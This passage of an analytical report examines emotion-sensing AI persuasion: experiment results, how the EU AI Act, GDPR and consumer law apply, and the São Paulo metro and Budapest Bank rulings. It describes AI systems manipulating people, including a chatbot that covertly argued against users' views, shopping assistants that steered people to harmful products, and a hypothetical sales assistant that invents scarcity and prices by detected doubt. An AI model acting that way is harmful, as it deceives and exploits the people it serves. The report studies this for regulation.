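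The comparison conditions also differed. The heart-rate chatbot could write only two sentences at a time, which left it little room for facts, and the version without signals asked a question in most of its replies. It is easier to improve on a weak persuader than on one that already moves opinions by 8 or 9 points. Dividing each result by the standard deviation of the ratings would put them in the same units but would not remove any of these differences.

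Even large, precise experiments may overstate how much AI persuades people in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary use. For some, it secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. An everyday assistant that secretly used emotion sensing to persuade people would face the same difficulty, because it could rarely argue for a view without revealing its aim.

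### If personalisation adds little, does sensing?

A chatbot that gains only 0.43 points from knowing a person's age, politics and stated opinion might still gain more from seeing their face, because expressions provide a different kind of information. If a customer's expression changes when the assistant mentions a guarantee, that change might show whether mentioning it helped. The customer's age can't show this because it is the same before and after.

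A simple model shows how far the argument holds. Suppose a chatbot has to choose between two arguments that work equally well on average, though each works better on some people. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between the two arguments' effects. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between that difference and the chatbot's prediction of it. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing by the prediction instead of at random gains

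$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\rho\,\sigma$$

Personalisation may have gained only 0.43 points because people differ little in which argument suits them (a small $\sigma$), or because background facts predict these differences poorly (a small $\rho$). Perfect predictions would gain $0.43/\rho$ points. A perfect sensor could therefore gain at most 0.86 points if background facts have a correlation of 0.5 with these differences, or 4.3 points if the correlation is 0.1. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues favour the first explanation, which would also limit the gain from sensing, but their average gain is compatible with either.

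The stronger reason to expect little from sensing is that the person's typed replies already reveal much of their reaction. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 points and predictions based on the person's words have a correlation of 0.5. Using the words alone would then gain 2 points. Using only a camera whose predictions have a correlation of 0.2 would gain 0.8 points. Even if the camera's predictions were uncorrelated with those from the words, the two together would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.54$, so adding the camera to the words would gain only about 0.15 points more.

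This is the gain from one choice, and a conversation contains several. The camera would also add more if the words were less informative. A sofa customer who types only "ok" tells the assistant little, and a person listening to a long spoken answer gives no verbal feedback until it ends.

Paid experiments may also miss one benefit of sensing, which is helping to hold people's attention. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Participants in these studies were paid to take part, whereas a customer can close the browser at any time. If a camera detected boredom early enough for the AI to keep the customer there, it could increase sales without making any single argument more persuasive.

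Researchers could use the reward-model method to test whether sensing is useful. They would record people's faces or heart rates during several thousand text conversations, then train one model to predict changes of opinion from the words alone and another to predict them from both the words and the signals. If the second model were no more accurate than the first on new conversations, there would be little reason to expect the signals to help a chatbot choose its replies.

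## What the EU AI Act says about emotion recognition and manipulation

The EU regulates software that reads emotions, whether or not the software makes a chatbot more persuasive. The main law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), has one set of rules for AI systems that infer emotions and another for those that manipulate people. The furniture shop's webcam assistant could fall under either or both.

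Most of the duties fall on two kinds of company, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its business. If the shop buys its assistant from a software company, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

Under Article 25, the shop can also become a provider without writing any software, by giving a general-purpose system a purpose that the Act classifies as high-risk. A shop that sends webcam images to a general-purpose model and asks whether the customer looks doubtful would probably take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

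### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists many biometric characteristics, including the face, voice, gait, heartbeat, eye movements and typing rhythm. Software that infers emotions from how someone types therefore uses biometric data, unlike software that infers them from the typed text. The guidelines don't bind the courts. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* gives the end of 2026 as the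 deadline for the final version.

In EU data protection law, data count as biometric only if they can be used to identify the person. The Commission reads the AI Act as having no such condition, so a shop couldn't avoid the rules by not knowing who its customers are. But Recital 14, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, links the term to its meaning in data protection law, so a company that processes only an anonymous pulse could dispute the Commission's reading in court.

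Text is a large exclusion. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative assistants were told to work out people's emotions from the conversation, but they would not count as emotion recognition systems because people typed their messages. The legal boundary depends on the kind of data, not on how much the software can find out about someone. El-Tawil and colleagues found that software could estimate how pleasant speakers' feelings were at least as well from the words alone as from the sound alone.

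Transcripts of speech are harder to classify. A transcript leaves out prosody, so a company could argue that analysing it is the same as analysing typed text. A regulator could reply that the system as a whole takes a voice as its input. The Commission's examples deal with typed text and don't settle this question.

Recital 18 lists emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that wakes a drowsy driver is not an emotion recognition system. It also excludes detecting obvious expressions, gestures or vocal characteristics, such as a frown or a whisper, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that uses software to count how often its newsreaders smile. This is not emotion recognition unless the software also concludes that the newsreaders are happy.

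Avoiding the word "emotion" does little to keep a provider's system outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The Commission wants "emotions or intentions" read broadly enough to cover software that detects an "angry attitude". Recital 18 doesn't list hesitation, but the sofa shop wants to detect it because it indicates whether the customer intends to buy. The shop's assistant is therefore probably an emotion recognition system. A text chat that measured pauses between keystrokes to detect doubt could be one as well.

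### The ban in workplaces and education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban on the grounds that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor and that the science behind the technology is weak. It lists the technology's shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the four criteria Barrett and colleagues applied in their 2019 review.

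The Commission explained the ban in non-binding guidelines in February 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the guidelines say the ban applies only when four conditions are all met: someone markets or uses an AI system, the system infers emotions, this happens in a workplace or education institution, and there is no medical or safety reason for it.

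Lawyers and regulators have summarised many of the guidelines' examples:

| Use | Banned by Article 5(1)(f)? |
|---|---|
| Call centre tracks its employees' emotions by webcam and voice | Yes |
| Call centre tracks its customers' emotions by voice | No |
| Employer monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls | Yes |
| Supermarket films its employees to see whether they are happy | Yes |
| School monitors whether students are paying attention | Yes |
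| Emotion detection in an online language course | No |
| Inferring emotions from written text | No |
| Detecting a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents | No |

The banned examples come from Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, and *Prohibited practices*, a list from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The permitted examples come from CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. The ban also covers recruitment and probation, according to HRD.

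The same system picks up both speakers in a customer service call, so a call centre that wants to analyse its customers' emotions has to keep its employees' voices out of the analysis. It might still rank employees by how angry their customers sound, which seems to fall outside this ban because the ban concerns workers' own emotions. But the Act separately classifies AI systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk.

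The examples of attention and fatigue are also hard to tell apart. A student who stops looking at the screen may be bored, which the Commission treats as an emotion, or tired, which is a physical state. The same eye-tracking software could report either, so whether a school can use it may depend on the label the provider chooses.

HRD reports that the guidelines make another exception for employees who use such tools for personal training, if the results don't go to the people responsible for human resources. The Act itself contains only the medical and safety exceptions, so an employer who relies on this one is trusting the Commission's interpretation.

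The definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether an employer could use webcams to infer which employees intend to resign. The ban does not mention biometric data either, but the Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data. An employer can therefore analyse the mood of staff emails without breaching this particular ban.

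### High-risk systems

Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. The Commission includes in this category police body cameras that look for aggression, games that measure players' excitement and call-centre systems that pass angry customers to a human agent. A smartwatch that tells its owner how they feel is also high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result.

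Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. But the law firm Cuatrecasas points out that the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, for example to predict their behaviour. The sofa assistant judges a customer's state of mind to predict what will make them buy, so it would almost certainly not qualify for the exemption.

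The European Commission's guidance is not quite consistent on the exemption. Its draft high-risk guidelines allow for it, but its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe every emotion recognition system that isn't banned as high-risk.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system must record events automatically while it runs. An outside body must assess whether an emotion recognition system complies, unless the provider has fully applied official European standards and chooses to assess the system itself.

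A deployer has to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so. If the logs include both the emotion scores and the assistant's replies, they could give an auditor the record that a sensing loop otherwise lacks.

Providers also have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions how they measured it. The Act does not specify what the software's output should be compared with. A provider could accurately report how well its software matches listeners' ratings, and a shop might take that figure as evidence that the software detects how customers feel. El-Tawil and colleagues found that agreement with the speakers' own ratings can be far lower. A technical standard that required providers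 to report both figures would solve this problem.

### Telling people about the sensor

Under Article 50(3), a deployer must inform people when it exposes them to an emotion recognition system. The duty covers children as well as adults, and applies to both live analysis and recordings that the deployer analyses later. The deployer must give the information clearly and no later than the first exposure. The Commission suggests a pop-up before a computer game starts to tell players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions.

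The European Commission's list of answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, confirms that the deployer doesn't have to explain why it is using emotion recognition. Under the Act, the sofa shop could display "This assistant uses your camera to recognise emotions" and leave out that customers who look doubtful get a lower price. However, data protection law separately requires the shop to disclose its purpose.

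Article 50(3) also does not require a constant indicator or an off switch, both of which Wei and colleagues recommended after their heart-rate experiment. That study was too small to establish that telling people about sensors fails to protect them, but it gives a reason to test how such notices affect what people do, as well as whether people notice and understand them.

Article 50(1) requires the provider to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty also applies to text chatbots.

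### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) applies to any AI system, with or without a sensor. For a system to breach it, four things have to be true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
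4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Subliminal techniques rely on something people can't consciously perceive, such as an image that appears too briefly to notice. The customer can perceive all of the sofa assistant's messages, but not that the assistant chose them in response to a frown. Recital 29 includes manipulative techniques that people are unaware of, so hidden adaptation might qualify, but the Act does not mention sensing loops.

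The false claim that another buyer has the last sofa in their basket is easier to classify because it is deceptive. A company might object that nobody programmed the lie and that the software found it by testing messages. The second condition covers effects as well as aims, and according to Recital 29 the company need not have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" in the first condition leaves room for argument, at least until the company sees in its own records what the system tells people.

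The third condition concerns decisions. Most of the persuasion experiments measured opinions, and a shift of half a point on a seven-point scale is not a decision. The shopping experiment by Sabour and colleagues is closer to what a regulator would need. People switched to a harmful product in 61.4% of decisions with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. If the manipulative assistant never prevented a bad choice that someone would otherwise have made, the share of harmful switches that it caused is

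$$\frac{61.4 - 28.3}{61.4} \approx 54\%$$

The share is 42% if calculated with the study abstract's figure of 35.8% for the neutral assistant. Either way, a regulator could show that the assistant changed many decisions but could not say whose. Article 5(1)(a) refers to groups as well as individuals, which should make this kind of statistical evidence usable, though a court may want more.

Significant harm is the hardest condition for a regulator to prove in a case involving an ordinary shop. Recital 29 describes it as a sufficiently important effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the Commission's examples include AI-driven designs that manipulate people into "substantial financial commitments". A customer who pays €600 for a sofa they can afford but didn't quite want has probably not suffered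 significant harm, though one who takes out a loan they can't repay may have.

Small losses can also add up. Recital 29 mentions harm that accumulates over time, and the ban covers harm to a group. If an assistant tricked 100,000 customers into spending an extra €50 each, they would lose €5 million in total. It is unsettled whether that counts as significant harm to a group when no single customer lost much. EU consumer law has a similar test for distorted decisions but does not require significant harm.

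Advertising has no general exemption. Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices* that the Commission expects the ban to help prevent harmful AI-driven advertisements. But under Recital 29, common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. An honest discount for a customer who looks doubtful would therefore be hard to challenge under Article 5, even if the customer didn't know why it was offered.

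### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A system that presses a true but one-sided sales pitch on people with dementia could therefore fall under the ban.

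Recital 29 gives extreme poverty as an example of a social or economic situation that can make people vulnerable. It doesn't mention grief, loneliness or anger, which are the kind of vulnerability an emotion sensor is best suited to detect. An assistant that waits until a customer sounds upset and then presses for a sale is exploiting a passing mood. To apply Article 5(1)(b), a regulator would have to connect that mood to the customer's age, disability or social or economic situation. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

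A sensing loop could also exploit a listed vulnerability without anyone choosing to. Suppose the shop's software finds that false urgency works best on customers who speak slowly and pause often. Many of these customers may be old or have a cognitive disability, even though the software doesn't label them that way. The words "or the effect" suggest that this could breach the ban, but it's unclear how much the shop would have to know before a court found that its system "exploits" the vulnerability.

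### Dates and fines

In July 2026, shortly before the high-risk rules were due to apply, the EU postponed them. The change came in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates for the rules on emotion recognition and manipulation:

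| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5(1)(a), (b) and (f) | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |

As of December 2026, the bans and the duty to inform people are in force, but the high-risk duties are not. The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

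The Omnibus did not delay the duty to inform people, but it gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content, including synthetic speech, so that software can detect it. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on these duties in July, but they would apply only on formal adoption, once all the translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The translations are now on the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

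If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the high-risk requirements take effect in December 2027, the Omnibus lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Sellers of emotion recognition software therefore have a reason to launch before that date. The exemption may not last long for an AI sales assistant, because its maker is likely to replace the language model or add new sensors. It is unclear which of these updates would count as a significant change.

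The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) explains this rule for the duty to inform. A furniture shop with an annual turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000 for failing to tell customers about the sensor and €140,000 for a banned practice. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limits would be €300 million and €700 million.

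National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority would normally handle the sofa shop, while the AI Office would handle a voice assistant that Google built on Gemini.

### Four systems under the Act

The shop may use its webcam assistant on customers, but since August 2026 it has had to tell them that the assistant recognises emotions. The high-risk duties will follow in December 2027, unless the system is exempt because it launched earlier. If the assistant falsely says that a sofa is the last one, the manipulation ban applies only if significant harm is likely. Selling expensive furniture on credit to people who can't afford it would come much closer to that threshold than selling them a cushion.

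Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited the shop from using the same software to check whether its sales staff look enthusiastic. The ban applies even if the staff are told and consent. When an employee serves a customer by video, the software may analyse the customer's face but not the employee's.

A headset chatbot like the one Wei and colleagues tested would probably also be a high-risk system if a company sold it to the public. It receives the user's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to infer the user's state. The smartwatch in the Commission's example similarly uses signals such as heart rate to detect whether its owner is sad, curious or bored. A provider might claim that its headset measures only mental workload, which is neither a typical emotion nor a physical state like fatigue. The guidelines don't resolve that case.

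The company would have to tell users about the sensing from the start, so it could not copy the first half of the experiment, in which people were unaware of it. Researchers have more freedom because the Act does not cover systems that exist solely for scientific research. Recital 29 names virtual reality as a technology that could make manipulation easier, since it gives the system more control over what people see and hear. Still, a chatbot does not cause significant harm by changing someone's opinion about social media, though it might by persuading a patient not to take medicine.

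The voice model that adapts to a speaker's tone without naming an emotion is the least settled of the four. A voice can supply biometric data, so the question is whether the system's purpose is to infer emotions. The provider can argue that the model only converts input audio into output audio and never identifies a feeling. A regulator can reply that a model that reliably apologises to people who sound frustrated must be detecting frustration in some form, even without labelling it.

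The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by what the provider writes in its instructions and advertising. Hume AI makes its voice agent's purpose fairly plain by describing it as answering frustration in an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy. Google's guide more vaguely describes adapting to the user's expression and tone. Two models that behave identically could therefore fall into different legal categories because their providers describe them differently. The Commission accepts that AI companions could count as emotion recognition systems if they infer feelings from voice or video calls, but it gives no test for models that don't output emotion labels. If regulators exempted such models, providers would have a reason to remove the emotion scores that make their systems easier to audit.

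### Is the ban too narrow or too broad?

Critics who think the ban is too narrow can argue from the Act's own reasoning that if emotion recognition is too unreliable for judging employees, it is also too unreliable for judging customers. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on AI that infers emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. Rosenberg's proposal to ban real-time feedback loops that optimise persuasion would also go further than the Act, which regulates emotion recognition and manipulation separately.

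The reply is that employees and students usually can't refuse, whereas a customer can close the browser. The high-risk duties, the notice and the ban on manipulation also protect customers. This answer is reasonable for the sofa shop but weaker for someone phoning the only company that can restore their electricity. It is weaker still until December 2027, when the high-risk duties take effect. The case for Rosenberg's proposal to ban the loop itself rests on a risk that nobody has measured, because no experiment has yet isolated a persuasive benefit from real emotional signals. A ban on manipulation that required less than significant harm would address the sofa shop's lie directly, whether or not the shop used a camera.

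The opposite complaint is that the rules treat harmless products like dangerous ones. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicts that the high-risk status of mood-reading smartwatches will cause debate in the wearables industry. A watch that shows its owner a private mood chart has the same classification as a police camera that flags aggressive people, although a mistake by the watch usually matters much less.

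The Commission answers that inferring emotions is intrusive even if only the user sees the result. That justifies some protection, but not necessarily the same duties for both products. The exemption for low-risk systems would be the natural way to separate them, but a watch that evaluates its owner's moods is probably profiling its owner, which would rule out the exemption. The critics have a good case for lighter duties on products that only inform their owner, but it doesn't cover a watch that passes the mood to a sales assistant.

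## Two rulings on emotion analysis of customers: São Paulo's metro and Budapest Bank

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, a court in Brazil and a regulator in Hungary ruled against companies that used software to estimate their customers' emotions. One company ran a metro line in São Paulo and filmed passengers looking at advertisements. The other was a Hungarian bank that analysed recordings of customers' phone calls. Nothing in the court and regulator documents indicates that either system adapted its message to a person's signals, so the rulings concern the first two steps of the sensing loop, measurement and inference.

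### Cameras beside the advertisements

ViaQuatro operates Line 4 of the São Paulo metro. In 2018 it installed "interactive digital doors" with advertising screens and cameras in seven stations. The consumer group Idec sued on 30 August that year. According to a public prosecutor's opinion available from JOTA (2018), a legal news outlet, Idec complained that the cameras were collecting passengers' images and biometric data without consent.

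The São Paulo Court of Appeals judgment (2021), written by first-instance judge Patrícia Martins Conceição, includes ViaQuatro's description of the technology. The software counted people, estimated their gender, age group and emotions, and measured how long they stayed and how long they paid attention. ViaQuatro said this produced only statistics.

Alana's *Amicus Curiae* (2019), a brief from a children's rights organisation that joined the case, quotes Idec's complaint. Idec called the practice a kind of automated market research done without the participants' permission. It argued that ViaQuatro could sell the data to other companies, which could target their advertising based on the reactions.

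Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022) describes a plan to show passengers personalised advertisements, but the judgment does not establish that the doors ever showed them. ViaQuatro maintained that the screens worked independently of the camera software. After the court ordered it to switch off the cameras, ViaQuatro asked to keep showing advertisements, and the court confirmed that the order did not prevent this.

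An advertiser could still have used the statistics to choose its next advertisement. That would be a slower feedback loop, in which one crowd's reactions determine what a later crowd sees. Faces are also better suited to this use. Cowen and colleagues found from their webcam recordings that the average of many faces reveals far more about a video's emotional effect than one face does.

### Why ViaQuatro lost

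ViaQuatro mainly argued that its software detected faces without recognising anyone. It also said the system stored no images and processed no personal data, and that its contract with the state allowed it to earn money from advertising.

The judge ruled against ViaQuatro on 7 May 2021. She held that the company had to prove its claims about the system and had failed to. ViaQuatro had not asked for an expert inspection of the doors. Instead, it wanted to use an expert's report from a separate case, in which three individuals had sued the company and lost. The judge refused because Idec and the other parties had never had a chance to question that expert. The expert had in any case examined identical equipment, not the doors themselves.

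ViaQuatro would have lost even if it had proved that its software recognised nobody, because the judge held that it had collected passengers' images for commercial gain without their knowledge or consent. Nobody disputed that passengers had not been told, either before or afterwards. This violated their rights under Brazil's Consumer Defence Code to clear information and to protection against coercive or unfair commercial methods. The judge also agreed with the prosecutor that the worst abuse was making the survey compulsory. Passengers could avoid it only by staying out of the cameras' view in stations they needed to use to get to work.

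The judge also relied on Brazil's general data protection law, which came after the doors were installed but which she applied to any future use of them. She reasoned that detecting a face, even without identifying the person, seems to involve biometric data. The law treats such data as sensitive, so ViaQuatro needed specific consent. The cameras had also filmed children, whose images have extra protection in Brazil.

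The judge's reasoning did not depend on the software's accuracy, so the survey would have been unlawful even if every estimate had been right. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had filed an expert opinion in the case warning that emotion detection lacked a scientific basis, as its *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020) describes.

She ordered ViaQuatro not to collect images, sounds or other personal data through the equipment without passengers' prior consent. To resume, the company would first have to give them clear and specific information. It also had to pay R$100,000 (about US$19,000 at the time) in "collective moral damages". These compensate for harm to a community's shared values and go to a public fund, so individual passengers received nothing.

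Idec had asked for R$100 million, based on the line's average passenger numbers, the ticket price and ViaQuatro's revenue. The judge found the method reasonable but the result far too high, partly because nobody had proved that ViaQuatro shared the images or stored them permanently. She also worried that such a large payment might harm the metro service or push up fares.

Both sides appealed. According to Idec (2023), the appeal court ruled against ViaQuatro again on 10 May 2023 and raised the damages to R$500,000, though the company could still appeal. Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo* gives the number of passers-by the first ruling would protect, which puts the higher award at about R$1.43 per person. The ban on filming without consent probably mattered more to ViaQuatro than the damages, since few commuters would stop to give consent.

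### Overnight analysis at Budapest Bank

While looking into another matter, Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, learned that Budapest Bank was automatically analysing its customer service calls. It opened an investigation in 2021 and issued its decision on 8 February 2022.

*Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the authority's summary of the case on the European Data Protection Board's website, describes how the bank analyzed customer service calls. The bank recorded every call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied. Employees used the ranking to choose whom customer service would call back to ask what was wrong. The software kept the results with the recording for 45 days.

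Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) lists silences and the speed, volume and tone of speech among the features the software measured. The investigation covered the period from May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, to September 2021.

The bank wanted to use the results to monitor call quality, prevent complaints and rate its staff's work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice recording analysis*. Conformally's *Hungarian National Authority for Data Protection and the Freedom of Information* adds that it wanted to keep customers from leaving.

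The software analysed calls only after they had ended. The bank could respond to a customer's anger the next day at the earliest, and an employee decided whether to respond at all. The bank's system was still closer to a sensing loop than the metro cameras were, because its analysis of a customer could affect how the bank treated that same customer. A follow-up call meant to keep an unhappy customer may well be an attempt to persuade them, but the software did not choose the words and could not adjust them to the customer's reaction.

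The authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000 in the authority's own summary, and from €634,000 to €700,000 in other accounts), a record sum according to NAIH's *Report of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság on its activities* (2023). It also ordered the bank to stop processing customers' emotional states and to continue the data processing only in compliance with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers.

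### The GDPR rules the bank broke

A company that uses personal data in the EU needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent. Budapest Bank relied on its "legitimate interests", a basis that doesn't require the customer's agreement. To rely on this basis, a company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the customer's rights don't outweigh it.

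The bank had done this balancing only as a formality. In its impact assessment, it concluded that the analysis posed a high risk to customers' rights, but neither the assessment nor the balancing test included any real way to reduce that risk. They mentioned informing customers and letting them object, but the bank had neither safeguard in place. Without an adequate balancing test, the bank could not rely on legitimate interests, and it had no other legal basis for the analysis. The authority did not consider the use of AI unlawful in itself, according to a separate account by CMS.

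Liber and Bereczki (2025), both Hungarian lawyers, report in the Chambers guide's chapter on Hungary that the authority also found it disproportionate for the bank to analyse every incoming call.

The quality of the software also counted against the bank. According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR fine* (2022), the authority found the software poor at predicting customers' emotions. The authority also thought that AI could lawfully assess people's emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients. An unreliable score makes a balancing test harder to pass because the company has less benefit to weigh against the intrusion. More accurate software would have helped the bank with that test, but the bank would still have had to inform its customers.

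Articles 12 and 13 require a company to tell people clearly how and why it uses their data. Budapest Bank had given its customers only very general information and had not mentioned this analysis. A caller who hears that the bank records calls has no reason to suspect that software will rank them by how angry they sound.

Article 21 also gives people a right to object. If a company relies on legitimate interests, a customer can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it uses the data for direct marketing, it must stop whenever the customer objects, regardless of either side's reasons. The authority found that the bank had breached both rules, which suggests that the authority regarded the calls at least partly as marketing. The bank's system had no technical means of excluding anyone, and the bank knew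 this when it planned and ran the analysis. This also breached Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start.

### When an emotion score is biometric data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. It also covers biometric data, but only when a company processes them to identify someone. Article 4(14) counts data about a person's body or behaviour as biometric only if they allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

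Article 9 applies when a bank uses a customer's spoken phrase to confirm who they are at login. It probably doesn't apply when the bank checks the same recording for signs of anger, because the bank is not using the voice to identify anyone. The anger score is still personal data if the bank stores it with the customer's records, so the ordinary rules on lawful basis, information and objection apply. The authority's summary of the Budapest Bank decision lists no breach of Article 9.

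One reason to treat voice logins more strictly is that a criminal who steals the data behind one may be able to impersonate the customer, who can't change their voice as they would a password. An anger score doesn't create this risk, but it may reveal something the customer was trying to keep out of their voice. The GDPR has no special category for emotions, but a score that indicated depression could come under Article 9 as health data. A score for irritation with a bank normally would not.

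The AI Act defines biometric data in almost the same words but does not require that the data allow unique identification. The Brazilian judge reached a similar result by interpretation, although the decree she relied on refers to features collected for "automated recognition".

| Law | Must the data help to identify someone? | Emotion score from an unidentified face |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, and Article 9 also requires identification to be the purpose | Usually not special category data |
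| EU AI Act | No, according to the European Commission | Biometric data |
| Brazilian law, as the judge read it in 2021 | No | Sensitive biometric data |

A company can therefore operate an emotion recognition system under the AI Act, with all the duties that follow, without processing special category data under the GDPR. This matters in practice because Article 9 of the GDPR has no exception for legitimate interests. If Budapest Bank's anger scores had fallen under Article 9, the bank would have needed explicit consent or one of a few other narrow exceptions, and a better balancing test could not have made the analysis lawful.

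### The same rules in a live conversation

The sofa customer who switches on a webcam has agreed to be seen, but not necessarily to have software analyse their face for signs of doubt. If the shop relies on consent, the GDPR requires that consent to be specific and informed, so the shop has to tell the customer about the emotion analysis and its purpose. If the shop relies on legitimate interests, it has to weigh a few extra sales against the intrusion. The Hungarian authority's view that such analysis is justified only in rare cases suggests that the shop would struggle to justify it, at least in Hungary.

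Objections are harder to handle when emotion analysis happens in real time. Budapest Bank analysed calls overnight, so it could have removed the recordings of customers who objected during the day if it had built a way to do so. The sofa assistant reads a face within seconds and may change the price in its next sentence. The customer therefore needs a way to refuse before the camera takes its first reading, and the assistant must be able to work without the emotion scores.

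Without an employee in the process, Article 22 of the GDPR could also apply. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The Hungarian authority did not pursue this point because the bank's software made no direct decisions about customers. The sofa assistant, however, decides alone who gets a discount. A slightly cheaper sofa is probably not significant enough for Article 22, but a loan on better terms for customers who sound doubtful might be.

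## How consumer protection law applies to emotion-sensing sales and advertising

Data protection law restricts the collection and use of emotional signals. Consumer protection law governs how a seller treats a buyer, so it applies equally to an assistant that reads faces, a chatbot that reads only typed text and a human salesperson. It also has a lower threshold than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm.

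### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive, describes it as a general safety net that covers a trader's conduct before, during and after a sale. The Directive binds traders outside the EU if they target consumers there.

The Directive applies only to commercial practices, meaning any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The sofa assistant's choice of what to say next qualifies. A court then applies the most specific rules first, starting with a list of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. If a practice isn't on that list, the court considers whether it is misleading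 or aggressive.

A practice can mislead through a false statement or an omission. Telling a shopper that another buyer has the last sofa in their basket, when no one does, is a false statement about availability. A misleading omission hides information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

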